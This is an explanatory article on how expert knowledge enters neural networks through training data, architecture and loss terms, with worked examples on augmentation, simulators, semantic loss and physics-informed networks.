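# How expert knowledge is built into neural networks through data, loss and architecture

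## What it means to build knowledge into a learned model

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which a computer tunes until the function reproduces a set of examples. The examples are usually the main source of information, but people often know something about the problem before they collect any. A physicist who trains a network on measurements of falling bodies already knows the law of gravity, and a radiologist knows that a tumour is still a tumour when the scan is upside down. Background knowledge, or domain knowledge, is what people know about a problem independently of the training data. *A review of some techniques for inclusion of domain-knowledge* (Dash, Chitlangia and colleagues, 2022) lists forms of it that range from rules of thumb and taxonomies to probability distributions and causal connections.

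Researchers have two common reasons for putting such knowledge into a network by hand. Data may be too scarce or too expensive for the network to learn it unaided, or the knowledge may be a requirement that predictions have to respect, such as a natural law or a safety regulation.

### Training, and why data do not settle the answer

Training starts with data and an architecture, which is the arrangement of layers and connections in the network. The architecture determines the hypothesis set, which contains all the functions the model can represent. A loss function combines the model's errors into a single number, and training selects a function from the set by searching for parameters that make this number small.

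The usual search method is gradient descent. For example, it can fit the two-parameter model f(x) = ax + bx² to two measurements, (1, 1.2) and (2, 3.8), with the sum of squared errors as the loss. With a and b both at zero, the loss is 1.2² + 3.8² = 15.88. Its slope is −17.6 in the direction of a and −32.8 in the direction of b, so raising either parameter lowers the loss. Moving each parameter downhill by one hundredth of its slope gives a = 0.176 and b = 0.328, and the loss drops to about 5.05. Many more steps lead to a = 0.5 and b = 0.7, where the curve passes through both points and the loss is zero. Large networks learn in the same way, but they have up to billions of parameters and usually compute the slopes on a small batch of examples at a time.

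A loss of zero does little to determine what a model predicts away from the measured points. If we add the term c(x − 1)(x − 2) to the fitted curve, the new curve still fits perfectly for every value of c, because the term is zero at both measured points. But its prediction at x = −2 is 1.8 + 12c, which can be any number. A third measurement would determine c, but adding a term with three factors would make the prediction arbitrary again. The two-term model gives a definite prediction only because the person who chose it had already excluded the other curves.

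Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025), a review for scientists, traces the problem of choosing between such solutions to David Hume's doubts about inferring the unobserved from the observed. It traces the definition to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who in 1980 described bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples, and proved that a learner without any bias can do no better than memorise.

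A network has inductive biases whether or not an expert supplies them. One closely studied bias is a preference for simple functions. In the experiments in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), networks with a stronger preference did significantly better on simple target functions, but their advantage shrank as the target became more complex. Too strong a preference makes complex functions hard to find. Building in background knowledge adjusts these existing biases, which can help or hurt. In a thought experiment from *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), a hypothesis that assumes in advance that a statement is false does well if the statement is false, because it can spread its probability over better candidates, but produces "an absurdly stubborn set of beliefs" if the statement is true.

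### Four places where knowledge can enter

*Informed Machine Learning* (von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues, 2019), the standard overview of the field, defines informed machine learning as learning from a hybrid source of data and prior knowledge, where the knowledge comes from an independent source, has a formal representation and enters the learning process explicitly. The last two conditions exclude much ordinary practice, such as labelling images or picking useful input variables. An engineer doing this work draws on expertise, but nobody could identify it afterwards as a separate ingredient.

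Their survey sorts published methods by the source of the knowledge, by its form (equations, simulation results, logic rules, human feedback and so on) and by the place where it enters. There are four such places:

- **Training data.** Simulations can supply extra examples, or people can add changed copies of existing ones whose correct answers they know. The second practice has the name data augmentation.
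- **Hypothesis set.** The architecture can embody the knowledge. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position of an image, because an object is the same object wherever it appears. Knowledge-based networks of the 1990s turned logical rules into neurons and weights, and experts who draw a Bayesian network, a graph of named variables with a table of conditional probabilities for each, also shape the hypothesis set.
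- **Learning algorithm.** Most often this means an additional term in the loss that grows when the model violates a known equation or rule.
- **Final hypothesis.** People can check the trained model against what they know, and discard or flag predictions that conflict with it.

Most of the papers in the survey build knowledge into the hypothesis set or the learning algorithm. Better accuracy is the most common aim overall, but two other aims are especially common in particular places: saving data in methods that work through the training data, and conformity with the knowledge in checks on the finished model. Dash and colleagues divide the methods more simply into changes to the input, loss and architecture, and note that the changes become more complex in roughly that order.

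Apart from where they build the knowledge in, methods differ in how strictly they enforce it. A hard constraint is a rule the model cannot break because of how the model is built. A soft constraint is a rule the model can break but is rewarded in training for following. According to *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity* (2026), hard biases shrink the set of functions the model can learn and can be too restrictive, while soft biases keep the full set and steer the search within it.

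Wilson (2025) makes the strongest case for soft preferences in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calling hard restrictions unnecessary and arguably undesirable. Wilson's running example is a high-order polynomial with a penalty that grows with the power of x, so that training uses the higher powers only when they are needed to fit the data. On three one-dimensional problems, averaged over 100 fits, a 15th-order polynomial with this penalty did as well as or better than both a 2nd-order polynomial and an unpenalised 15th-order one at every training set size.

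There is also a theorem behind the argument. Give every candidate function h a weight P(h) before looking at the data, with the weights summing to one. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ √[ (log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2n ],

where R is the expected error on new data, R̂ the error on the n training examples, and Δ the range the error can take. The size of the hypothesis set appears nowhere in the formula. Take 10,000 examples, an error between 0 and 1, and δ = 0.05. A function with weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰ can do at most about 0.06 worse on new data than in training. For a function with weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ the margin is 0.59, which is close to no guarantee. An enormous hypothesis set is therefore harmless as long as some function with a high weight also fits the data. Whether the expert has put the high weights in the right place is another matter, and the theorem is silent on it.

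In a debate about language models and linguistics, Rawski and Heinz object to the distinction because every learner works under at least one hard constraint, a fixed class of computable hypotheses. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) replies that in large networks these outer limits affect what the network learns less than the soft constraints within those limits do. That seems right for large networks, but a soft constraint, however strong, is not enough for an engineer whose limit must never be crossed.

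### One rule, built in by every route

In the example with two measurements, an expert might know that the true curve is symmetric around zero, so f(x) = f(−x). This is an invariance, meaning that a certain change to the input, here flipping its sign, leaves the output unchanged. The plain fit violates it, with f(2) = 3.8 and f(−2) = 1.8. Checking the final model would reveal the discrepancy but not how to correct it.

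We can build in the symmetry through the training data by adding the mirrored points (−1, 1.2) and (−2, 3.8) and fitting again, which gives a = 0, b = 0.965 and f(−2) = 3.86. We can also build it in through the hypothesis set by removing the term ax, the only part of the model that changes when x changes sign. Fitting the remaining model, bx², gives the same b and the same prediction.

Deleting the term and adding mirrored points give the same result here because the model is so small. Deleting the term is a hard constraint, so no data could make the model asymmetric again. Mirrored points don't guarantee symmetry in a more flexible model, which could contain the term cx(x² − 1)(x² − 4). This term is zero at all four points and asymmetric elsewhere, so the mirrored data would not remove it.

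A third way to build in knowledge is through the loss. von Rueden and colleagues write the general recipe as a weighted sum of the error on the labels, an ordinary regulariser (a penalty that discourages needlessly complicated solutions) and a term that measures how far the model violates the knowledge. For the mirror rule, the last term can be 0.1 times the sum, over the data, of (f(x) − f(−x))². Since f(x) − f(−x) = 2ax, this comes to 0.1 × 4a² × (1 + 4) = 2a². The minimum of the new loss is at a = 0.053 and b = 0.937, with f(−2) = 3.64. The model is still slightly asymmetric because this fits the data slightly better. The penalty doesn't use measured values of y, so it could also include points where nobody has measured anything.

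A Bayesian can get the same numbers by treating the expert's opinion as a prior, a probability distribution over the parameters before the data arrive. The prior is a bell curve around zero for a and flat for b, about which the expert has no view. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the data given the parameters. If the measurement noise is Gaussian with variance σ² and the prior on a has variance τ², the most probable parameters minimise the sum of squared errors plus (σ²/τ²)a². When τ² is half of σ², the extra term is 2a², the same penalty as above, so the most probable values are again a = 0.053 and b = 0.937. The posterior, the distribution after seeing the data, also shows how uncertain those values are.

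Data augmentation and penalties are also closely related. Leen's *From Data Distributions to Regularization in Invariant Learning* showed that training on transformed examples is equivalent to training on the originals with an added regulariser. The first part of the regulariser penalises changes in the output when the input is transformed. The second measures the correlation between those changes and the model's errors on the data. Augmentation is equivalent to the first penalty alone only when this correlation is zero. The correlation is nearly zero when the transformations are very small and the model is flexible enough, and the weight of the penalty then equals the variance of the distortions. A mirror flip is too large a transformation for this approximation. Adding the two mirrored points brings a to exactly zero, whereas the first penalty alone, at the matching strength, leaves a =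 0.011.

### When the expert is wrong

Suppose the true curve is 0.5x + 0.7x² after all, and the experimenter measures each of the two points 100 times and gets the same reading for that point every time.

| Route | f(−2), two measurements | f(−2), each point measured 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fit | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| Term ax removed | 3.86 | 3.86 |
| Every point mirrored | 3.86 | 3.86 |
| Penalty summed over every example | 3.64 | 3.64 |
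| Fixed prior on a | 3.64 | 1.96 |

As examples are added, only the fixed prior loses influence. Its term stays at 2a² while the sum of squared errors grows, so a rises from 0.053 to 0.461 and continues towards 0.5. The penalty summed over every example grows at the same rate as the errors, so the balance between them stays the same. Mirrored points keep their influence too, because their number grows with the number of real points.

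Adding readings at −1 and −2 helps less than one might expect. The fits with the term removed or every point mirrored give 0.7x², which predicts 2.8 at both 2 and −2, where the true values are 3.8 and 1.8. With the penalty summed over every example, *a* rises to 0.357 and stays there, however often the experimenter repeats the readings.

The same arithmetic guided an early industrial application. In 1991 Roscheisen, Hofmann and Tresp, in *Neural Control for Rolling Mills*, set out to predict the force between the rolls of a steel mill. Measurements were noisy, and a single sheet of metal, which yielded three useful data points, cost a six-digit dollar sum. Engineers did have an analytic model, refined over decades and still only approximate. The network used a Gaussian prior centred on that model, and the best estimate at each location is then a weighted mean,

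(sum of the m measured values + k × the theory's value) / (m + k),

where k is the noise variance divided by the prior variance. The theory counts for as much as k measurements, and its influence fades as m grows. In the mirror example k is 2, so the expert's opinion is worth two direct readings of a that both came out at zero.

Roscheisen and colleagues built this prior into the training data by mixing points computed from the theory with real ones. Unlike mirrored points, the theory's points keep a fixed total weight, so their share falls as measurements accumulate. With 80 per cent theory points, the network's squared error was 18 per cent lower than the tuned analytic model's on the training data and 16 per cent lower on held-out data. With 40 per cent, it was 41 per cent lower on the training data but only 14 per cent lower on held-out data. The data were sparse and came from one mill,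 and the difference between 16 and 14 per cent is too small to support a firm conclusion. The clearer result is that no network trained without the theory beat the analytic model.

Later work supports the same conclusion. *How does Knowledge Injection Help in Informed Machine Learning?* (2023) combines a theoretical framework with controlled toy problems, and relates the possible gain from adding knowledge to the distance between that knowledge and the data. Wilson cites experiments on residual pathway priors, a method that turns a hard architectural constraint into a soft preference. The soft version was often as good as the hard one when a symmetry was exact, and did significantly better when the symmetry was approximate or absent.

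In the two-parameter model, the value of a shows how much of the mirror rule survived training. A large network has no single weight for a symmetry, and its design doesn't reliably show what it has learned. Convolutional networks are meant to be translation equivariant, which means that when the input image shifts, the network's internal representation should shift with it. Yet Wilson reports that vision transformers, which lack that constraint, can end up more equivariant after training, because sampling artefacts break the symmetry in the convolutional networks. Detecting this required measuring how the trained networks responded to shifted images.

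## Encoding knowledge in the training data

People can build knowledge into the training data by transforming existing measurements, running a simulator, or applying rules to invented inputs. The network and the training procedure do not change.

### Augmentation as an average over transformations

Data augmentation requires a set G of transformations whose effect on the correct answer is known. Each transformation g turns an input x into gx and its label y into gy. Rotating a photograph of a cat leaves the label alone, while rotating a molecule also rotates the forces on its atoms. Full augmentation trains on every transformed copy of every example, so the loss becomes an average over the transformations as well as the data:

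L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ (1/|G|) Σ_g ℓ( f(gxᵢ; θ), gyᵢ ),

where θ stands for the network's parameters, ℓ for the error on one example and |G| for the number of transformations. When G is very large, or continuous like the set of all rotations, training software usually draws a random g each time it uses an example, which estimates the same average.

In the mirror example, G has two members: leave x alone, or flip its sign. The average squared error for one measurement is then

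½(ax + bx² − y)² + ½(−ax + bx² − y)² = (bx² − y)² + a²x².

The parameter a no longer helps fit the data and appears only in a penalty, which totals 5a² over the two measurements. The slope of this penalty is 10a, so if a starts at zero, gradient descent never moves it. If a starts at any other value, each step of one hundredth of the slope shrinks it by a tenth.

Dong, Flinth and Gerken (2026), in *Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks*, worked out when a large network behaves in the same way. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set of them, and its prediction is the average over networks drawn from that distribution. The exact posterior is too hard to compute, so training adjusts a simpler distribution, such as an independent bell curve for each weight, to approximate it. According to their theorem, if this distribution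 starts out symmetric, gradient descent on the augmented data keeps it symmetric at every step, and the average prediction is exactly equivariant throughout. It holds under these conditions:

- Transforming the input has the same effect as rearranging the weights, apart from the matching change to the output. In the mirror example, flipping the sign of x does the same as flipping the sign of a.
- G is finite, the training set contains every transformed copy, and the noise model treats an answer and its transformed version alike.
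- The prior gives rearranged weights the same probability as the original ones.
- The simpler distribution belongs to an exponential family, a broad class that includes the bell curve but not mixtures of several, and rearranging the weights doesn't lead out of that family.
- The rearrangement preserves volume in the space of weights, and acts on the distribution's own parameters like a rotation or reflection, without stretching them.
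- Training uses plain gradient descent. The popular optimiser AdamW rescales the step for each parameter separately, which breaks the argument.

The theorem generalises an earlier result by Nordenfors, Ohlsson and Flinth for ordinary networks. Most of its conditions are mild, but common practice may not meet the rest, since engineers usually start from random weights and many use optimisers like AdamW. The Bayesian version covers only the average prediction, so a single network drawn from the distribution need not be symmetric.

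The starting point affected the results when Dong and colleagues trained networks on 5,000 small pictures of clothing, each shown in all four quarter-turn positions. From a random start, the predictions for a picture's four positions agreed with their most common answer 92.7 per cent of the time, and accuracy was 79.0 per cent. They then trained a network a quarter as wide and expanded it with rotated copies of each filter, so that training continued from a symmetric point. Agreement rose to between 96.3 and 96.8 per cent, and accuracy to at least 80.0 per cent. Agreement was still imperfect because a computer can average over only a finite number of draws.

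### Coverage

If we mirror only the first measurement, the data are (1, 1.2), (−1, 1.2) and (2, 3.8). The best fit has a = −0.091 and b = 1.018, which gives f(2) = 3.89 and f(−2) = 4.25. By the expert's rule, this fit is too high at −2, whereas the plain fit was too low. If a were zero, the best b would give f(2) = 3.91, above the measured 3.8. A slightly negative a brings f(2) closer to 3.8 but raises the curve at −2, where there is no mirrored point to limit the rise. The curve also has different values at 1 and −1, even though the data there are symmetric.

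*Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (Wang, 2026) tested the effect of coverage on a larger scale. It used artificial two- and three-dimensional worlds designed to behave identically in every orientation. In each world, a fixed random network determined how an action changed the state. An ordinary network learned to predict the next state from scenes rotated by random amounts up to a limit, which Wang gradually raised until it covered all rotations. A much smaller network with the symmetry built into its architecture learned from a narrow range of orientations without augmentation. The table gives the error in orientations outside the original training range, divided by the error inside it.

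| Training | Two dimensions | Three dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, narrowest range of rotations | 118.9 | 37.6 |
| Augmentation, all rotations | 1.06 | 1.46 |
| Symmetry built in, no augmentation | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last row follows from a proof, so the measurement mainly checks the code. With all rotations in the training data, augmentation nearly matched that row on this measure, but the ordinary network was still not symmetric. Its outputs differed depending on whether the input or the output was rotated, by up to 7.8 per cent of the output's size in two dimensions and 5.1 per cent in three. With the symmetry built in, the difference was about one part in ten million, which is rounding error.

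Larger networks and more data didn't make up for rotations missing from the training set. Wang limited augmentation to half a circle in two dimensions, or to rotations of at most 90 degrees in three, and tried networks with up to 313 times as many parameters as the symmetric one and up to 16 times as many scenes. The ratio of error outside the covered rotations to error inside them never fell below 21 in two dimensions or 41 in three. In two dimensions, more data raised the ratio because the error fell faster inside the covered half than outside it.

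These are small tests by a single author, run on a laptop. The artificial worlds consist of the same kind of components as the symmetric network, so that network could certainly represent them, which is rarely true of real data. A ratio of 1.00 means only that the error is equal in all orientations, not that it is small. The tests are good evidence that a network without built-in symmetry extrapolates badly to rotations absent from its training data, but weak evidence about how much this harms performance in practice.

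### When orientation carries information

Training on every orientation can also do harm. Photographs show baseballs in all orientations but coffee mugs mostly upright. Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025) call this distributional symmetry breaking in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, meaning that an input and its transformed version are not equally likely in the data, even if the correct answer transforms exactly as the symmetry requires. For example, a handwritten 6 looks much like a 9 after a half turn, so a network that sees both digits in every orientation loses orientation as the best clue for telling them apart.

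One test for a preferred orientation in a dataset is to rotate a random half of the examples, then train a small classifier to tell them from the untouched ones. If the data have no preferred orientation, the classifier can do no better than 50 per cent accuracy. It reached 98.3 per cent on QM9, a standard collection of small molecules, and above 90 per cent on ModelNet40, a benchmark of three-dimensional models of everyday objects.

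On ModelNet40, a network trained without rotation augmentation classified 78.1 per cent of the test objects correctly when they were upright, but only 16.9 per cent after random rotation. With augmentation, it scored about 62 per cent on both. Augmentation therefore lowered accuracy by 16 points on upright objects and raised it by 45 on rotated ones, so the better choice depends on which kind the network will be used on. A network with rotational symmetry built into its architecture scored 60.1 per cent, so using that method instead would not have avoided the drop in accuracy on upright objects.

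The molecules also have strongly preferred orientations, at least partly because the software that prepared them aligns them. Yet on QM7b, another set of molecules, augmentation roughly halved the error in predicting the dipole moment, even on test molecules in their usual orientation. Lawrence and colleagues attribute part of the difference to how much orientation reveals about the answer. They predicted the category of ModelNet40 objects from orientation alone with 12.5 per cent accuracy, against 8.9 per cent after random rotation. For the QM9 properties they tried, orientation was almost no help. They also suggest that small groups of atoms recur in many orientations within aligned molecules. The classifier's accuracy fell to 65.9 per cent on such local pieces of QM9, which fits this suggestion but doesn't show that the recurrence causes the benefit.

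There is also a theoretical reason why augmentation helps when the true function is exactly invariant. Suppose a linear regression has n examples, noise of variance σ² and d features, of which d₀ are invariant. If d is below n − 1 and there is no regularisation, the expected error beyond the noise is σ²d/(n − d − 1) without augmentation and σ²d₀/(n − d₀ − 1) with it. With 100 examples, 50 features, 10 of them invariant, and σ² = 1, the error falls from 1.02 to 0.11. Augmentation always helps in this setting because it removes features that the true function doesn't use, which number 40 in this example.

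This is no longer guaranteed when there are more features than examples, as in most large networks. A feature that changes under rotation may be closely correlated with an invariant one, and so help to estimate the invariant feature's effect from few examples. Augmentation makes the changing feature useless. In the simplified model that Lawrence and colleagues analysed, this increased the error when the correlations were strong and confined to a small number of directions.

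### Simulated examples

A simulator can produce new training examples without the real ones that augmentation needs to copy. An engineer writes down the equations that should govern the system, picks starting conditions and physical parameters at random, solves the equations numerically, and stores each input with the computed outcome as its label. The network then trains on these pairs as if they were measurements. In an early case, the rolling-mill network of 1991 learned partly from points computed with an analytic model.

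A simulator's errors carry over into the labels it generates. For example, a simulator of falling bodies that leaves out air resistance computes the same fall time from 20 metres, 2.02 seconds, for a steel ball and a feather. Training on more simulated drops brings the network closer to the simulator but does not improve its predictions for a real feather. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) identifies the simplification of complex phenomena as a major source of this sim-to-real gap, and adds that simulated data often lack the noise and rare events of real measurements.

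How to fix a mismatch between simulation and reality depends on its source. In robotics, *Physical AI* (2026) recommends calibrating the interface if commands reach the real robot late, and building a better model if a real part bends in a way the simulator ignores. Errors in the definition of success are easier to miss. For example, a simulator may count a part as inserted because it reached the right depth, even though it wouldn't hold in a real fixture. A robot trained this way will accurately perform the wrong action, and correcting it requires new supervision rather than more realistic physics.

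The usual safeguards don't reveal these errors if they rely on the same simulator. Dolgov (2026), in *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, trained a deliberately simple network on synthetic images to estimate a spacecraft's orientation. The method draws a region of possible orientations around each estimate, sized so that 90 per cent of the regions contain the true orientation on synthetic images. On photographs of a real mock-up, only 21 to 38 per cent did under diffuse light, and 9 to 15 per cent under a harsh lamp. Scaling up the data and the features cut the average rotation error on synthetic images from 1.65 to 1.03 radians, but changed the error on the lamp-lit photographs by only 0.05 radians. The estimator was poor even on synthetic images, since 1.03 radians is 59 degrees. Still, the synthetic results alone would have shown steady progress and well-calibrated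 confidence.

Training first on an imperfect simulator can still help a model. In *RealPDEBench*, Hu, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured water flowing around cylinders and foils and the light from a gas flame, and ran simulations with the same settings. They trained models on the simulations alone, on the measurements alone, or on the simulations and then the measurements, and tested all of them on measurements. The simulations differed significantly from reality, yet pre-training on them consistently improved accuracy and sped up learning. Simulations can compensate for some of the flaws in real measurements, such as camera noise and unobserved variables.

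### Rules turned into examples

Rules can supply labels in the same way as equations. In principle a doctor's rule, such as "refer any patient with these two symptoms", can label any number of invented patients. Hassantabar, Terway and Jha (2020), in *TUTOR*, developed a version of this for small tables of data:

1. Fit a probability distribution to the real rows and draw new rows from it.
2. Discard rows whose entries don't fit together, such as a patient marked diabetic despite a low blood glucose level.
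3. Label the remaining rows with a set of decision rules.
4. Train the network on these synthetic rows, then continue training on the real ones.

The last step makes the rules act as a prior. They determine the initial weights for training on real data, which can then adjust those weights. TUTOR also includes a variant that trains separate networks on synthetic and real rows and learns how to combine their outputs.

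On nine datasets, the better of the two schemes raised accuracy by an average of 2.6 points over an ordinary network. Adding a stage that adds and removes connections increased the gain to 3.4 points, and the full method matched the ordinary network's accuracy with 5.9 times less data. On one dataset of human movements, the rules were 87.5 per cent accurate and the ordinary network 93.2 per cent. Networks trained on the rules first still reached 93.8 to 94.2 per cent, so training on the real data must have corrected many of the rules' mistakes.

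However, Hassantabar and colleagues extracted the rules from a random forest (a collection of decision trees) fitted to the same real data, not from experts. By the definition of von Rueden and colleagues, the rules aren't prior knowledge, because they have no source independent of the training data. The network gained from the random forest's different inductive bias, which suits tabular data well. Expert rules could replace the forest's without other changes to the method, but the reported gains don't show how well they would work. Later methods apply the same idea more broadly, by sampling whole tasks from a prior or generating documents for a language model.

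### What the data route guarantees and costs

None of these methods guarantees that an ordinary network trained from random weights will obey the rule on a new input. Testing gives the strongest assurance, but the test cases must come from outside the process that generated the training examples, or they will share its gaps and errors.

Training on every transformed copy of an example takes more computation as the number of transformations grows. Quarter turns and mirror images together give only eight versions of a picture, but ten interchangeable particles can appear in 3,628,800 orders. Training on a random sample of these versions reduces the computation but gives up the full coverage that the theorem assumes. With simulation, the work shifts to building and running the simulator, and some real measurements are still needed to find where it is wrong.

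With this approach, the expert only has to produce examples. Nobody needs to express the knowledge as a formula that gradient descent can use, or redesign the network around it. If a simulator produces the examples, it can even be a closed commercial program, as long as it returns an answer for each input.

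## Encoding knowledge in the loss function

Training examples can only illustrate a rule. If an expert can write the rule as a formula, a term in the loss function can apply it directly. The basic form is

total loss = data loss + λ × rule violation,

where λ (lambda) is the price of a violation. In the penalty for the mirror rule, λ was 0.1.

Gradient descent requires a measure of rule violation that changes when the weights change slightly. A simple count of broken rules usually stays the same after such a change, so it gives no direction for updating the weights. The methods below replace the count with a quantity that shrinks gradually as the model comes closer to obeying the rule.

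### Finding λ from a limit

Experts rarely know what λ should be, but they may know how much violation they can tolerate. Lagrange-multiplier training, a technique from constrained optimisation, starts from that limit and adjusts λ during training. If L(θ) is the data loss, C(θ) the average violation and d the limit, the problem is

min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0, of L(θ) + λ(C(θ) − d).

Wherever C exceeds d, the maximisation pushes λ up without end, so a solution has to respect the limit. In practice the computer alternates between two small steps:

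θ ← θ − η × slope of [L(θ) + λC(θ)]

λ ← max(0, λ + η′(C(θ) − d)),

where η and η′ are step sizes. The second step raises λ while the model exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise, but never below zero.

For the curve ax + bx² and its two measurements, let C be the average of (f(x) − f(−x))² over the two points, which equals 10a². Set the limit on C to 0.1. The plain fit has a = 0.5 and C = 2.5, which is 2.4 above the limit. With η′ = 0.01, the first update raises λ from 0 to 0.024. If the steps are small enough, λ settles at 0.094, where a = 0.1 and C equals the limit.

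At that solution, the squared asymmetry is 0.04 at x = 1 and 0.16 at x = 2, so the model meets the limit on average but exceeds it by 60 per cent at x = 2. Giving every training example its own limit and λ would fix this for those examples, but not for new ones. In large networks, λ can also overshoot and oscillate, so the model may be over the limit when training stops. These weaknesses matter most where the limit concerns safety, as in some training methods for language models.

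### Logical rules

Semantic loss, a method from 2018, applies to rules about a network's yes-or-no outputs. The network assigns each output a probability of being true. Treating the outputs as independent, the method computes the probability that the rule holds and takes the negative logarithm as the loss. Suppose the rule is "exactly one is true" and the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.4. The rule can hold in three ways:

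0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.336 + 0.036 + 0.096 = 0.468.

The loss is −ln 0.468 = 0.759. Its slopes with respect to the three probabilities are −0.085, 0.769 and 0.812, so gradient descent lowers the second and third and slightly raises the first. This calculation requires no label, and Dash, Chitlangia and colleagues consider the method particularly useful when many examples are unlabelled (*Incorporating Domain Knowledge into Deep Neural Networks*, 2021).

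A simpler penalty might measure only how far the sum of the probabilities is from one. Three outputs of one third each would incur no penalty, although independent draws with those probabilities give exactly one true output only 44 per cent of the time. Their semantic loss is 0.81, higher than in the first example.

The loss is zero for any confident answer that obeys the rule, even a wrong one. On unlabelled examples, it tends to strengthen the network's existing prediction, so it can make the network confident in an early mistake.

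The rule can also conflict with the data. Suppose two conditions can't occur together, but noisy records list each one for 60 per cent of similar patients. A model fitted only to the records gives each condition a probability of 0.6, and so gives both together a probability of 0.36. If we add the semantic loss with λ = 1 to the usual logarithmic loss on the labels, the total loss is lowest when each condition has a probability of 0.46. The model then fits the records less well, and the probability of breaking the rule is still 0.21.

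Complicated rules can also take a lot of computation to evaluate. "Exactly one of three" holds in only three cases, but a rule about 30 outputs may involve up to a billion combinations, unless software can find a compact way to add them up. An alternative, which Dash and colleagues attribute to Fischer and others, translates each "and", "or" and "equals" in the rule into its own loss term.

### Differential equations

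A physics-informed neural network, or PINN, has a penalty for violating a differential equation, which relates a quantity to its rates of change. The heat equation for a thin rod is

∂u/∂t = α ∂²u/∂x²,

where u(x, t) is the temperature at position x and time t, and α depends on the material. The right-hand side is negative where the temperature curve bends downwards, as it does around a hot spot, so hot spots cool. The network takes x and t as inputs and outputs an estimate û(x, t). Deep learning software can differentiate this output exactly, which gives the residual, the amount by which the estimate violates the equation:

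r(x, t) = ∂û/∂t − α ∂²û/∂x².

For example, take α = 1 and the estimate û = e^(−ct) sin(πx). Its residual is (π² − c)û. With c = 8, the residual in the middle of a rod of length one is 1.87 at time zero. With c = π², about 9.87, it is zero everywhere and the equation holds. The full loss is

L(θ) = (1/N_d) Σ (û(xᵢ, tᵢ) − uᵢ)² + λ_b (1/N_b) Σ (û(xⱼ, tⱼ) − gⱼ)² + λ (1/N_r) Σ r(xₖ, tₖ)².

The first sum compares the network's output with N_d measured temperatures. The second compares it with the known temperatures g at N_b points, at the starting time and at the ends of the rod. The third covers N_r sampled points, often called collocation points, which need no measurements. *Beyond Data-Driven*, a review by Labeb, Sallam and colleagues (2026), describes two main uses of this loss. One is to solve the equation, which doesn't require the first sum. The other is to estimate α, a property of the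 material, from a few temperature readings by including the first sum and letting training adjust α along with the network.

The penalty doesn't check the equation between the sampled points. Let x₁, x₂ and so on be their positions, and suppose the measurements and starting temperatures are at those positions too. Then, as with the curve through two measurements, we can add to the exact solution the term

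K x(1 − x)(x − x₁)³(x − x₂)³…

This term and its first two derivatives are zero at every sampled position, and the term is also zero at both ends of the rod. The total loss therefore stays at zero for every value of K, no matter how wrong the temperatures are between the sampled positions.

Langer (2026), in *The Ill-Posed Foundations of Physics-Informed Neural Networks and Their Finite-Difference Variants*, proved that networks have the same problem. For a sufficiently wide network with at least two layers and any finite set of points, if the loss has a minimum, infinitely many functions reach it, and some are arbitrarily far from the true solution. The theorem does not establish whether training will find one of these bad functions.

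### Failures on simple equations

In practice, training often went wrong or got stuck. In *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021) tested PINNs on equations with known solutions. One was the convection equation, ∂u/∂t + β ∂u/∂x = 0, which moves a pattern sideways at speed β without changing its shape. If the pattern starts as sin(x), the solution is sin(x − βt). Another was a reaction-diffusion equation, ∂u/∂t = ν ∂²u/∂x² + ρu(1 − u), in which a substance spreads at a rate ν and grows at a rate ρ. The table shows relative errors, averaged over at least ten runs.

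| Equation | Ordinary PINN | Best remedy shown |
|---|---|---|
| Convection, β = 20 | 75% | 1.0% |
| Convection, β = 30 | 90% | 2.0% |
| Convection, β = 40 | 96% | 5.3% |
| Reaction-diffusion, ρ = 5, ν = 2 | 51% | 1.2% |
| Reaction-diffusion, ρ = 5, ν = 6 | 96% | 1.7% |

For convection, Krishnapriyan and colleagues trained the network first at a low β and then raised it in stages. For reaction-diffusion, they trained it on one short time interval after another, using the solution at the end of each interval as the starting point for the next. Neither remedy changed the architecture, so the network must already have been able to represent good solutions. They blamed the penalty for making the loss difficult to minimise. Adjusting λ didn't solve the problem, because a lower value made training easier but left solutions that violated the equation.

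### What later work repaired

Failed networks often had a large error even though their loss was close to zero. In *FP64 is All You Need*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) traced this to rounding. Researchers commonly train PINNs with L-BFGS, an optimiser that stops when its progress falls below about one part in ten million. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can barely register changes that small, so the optimiser stops too early. With 64-bit arithmetic (double precision), the average error on convection at β = 50 fell from 69 to 0.6 per cent. When they continued training a failed network in double precision, its error dropped steeply, so it can't have been trapped.

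Andersen and Matsubara (2026), in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, found that double precision wasn't enough. On a wave equation, it worked with a grid of 10,201 sampled points but failed with 144. When they plotted the residual of failed networks, it dipped at the sampled points and rose between them, much as the extra term in the rod example would make it do. They added a penalty on the slope of the residual, so that a low value at one point extends to its surroundings. Combined with double precision, this reduced the error on four standard test equations to between 0.0005 and 0.04 per cent, with up to 23 times fewer points than earlier methods.

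The slope penalty still applies at only a finite number of points. If the extra term for the rod used fourth powers instead of cubes, it would avoid this penalty too. But the penalty makes training more likely to reach a good solution.

In a controlled comparison, *Neither Precision Nor Architecture Alone* (He and Yuan, 2026) counted a run as successful if its error was below 5 per cent. On convection at β = 50, double precision raised an ordinary network's successes from none to one in five runs. That count understates the improvement, since four of the five errors fell from at least 80 per cent to 8 per cent or less, though the other fell only to 74 per cent.

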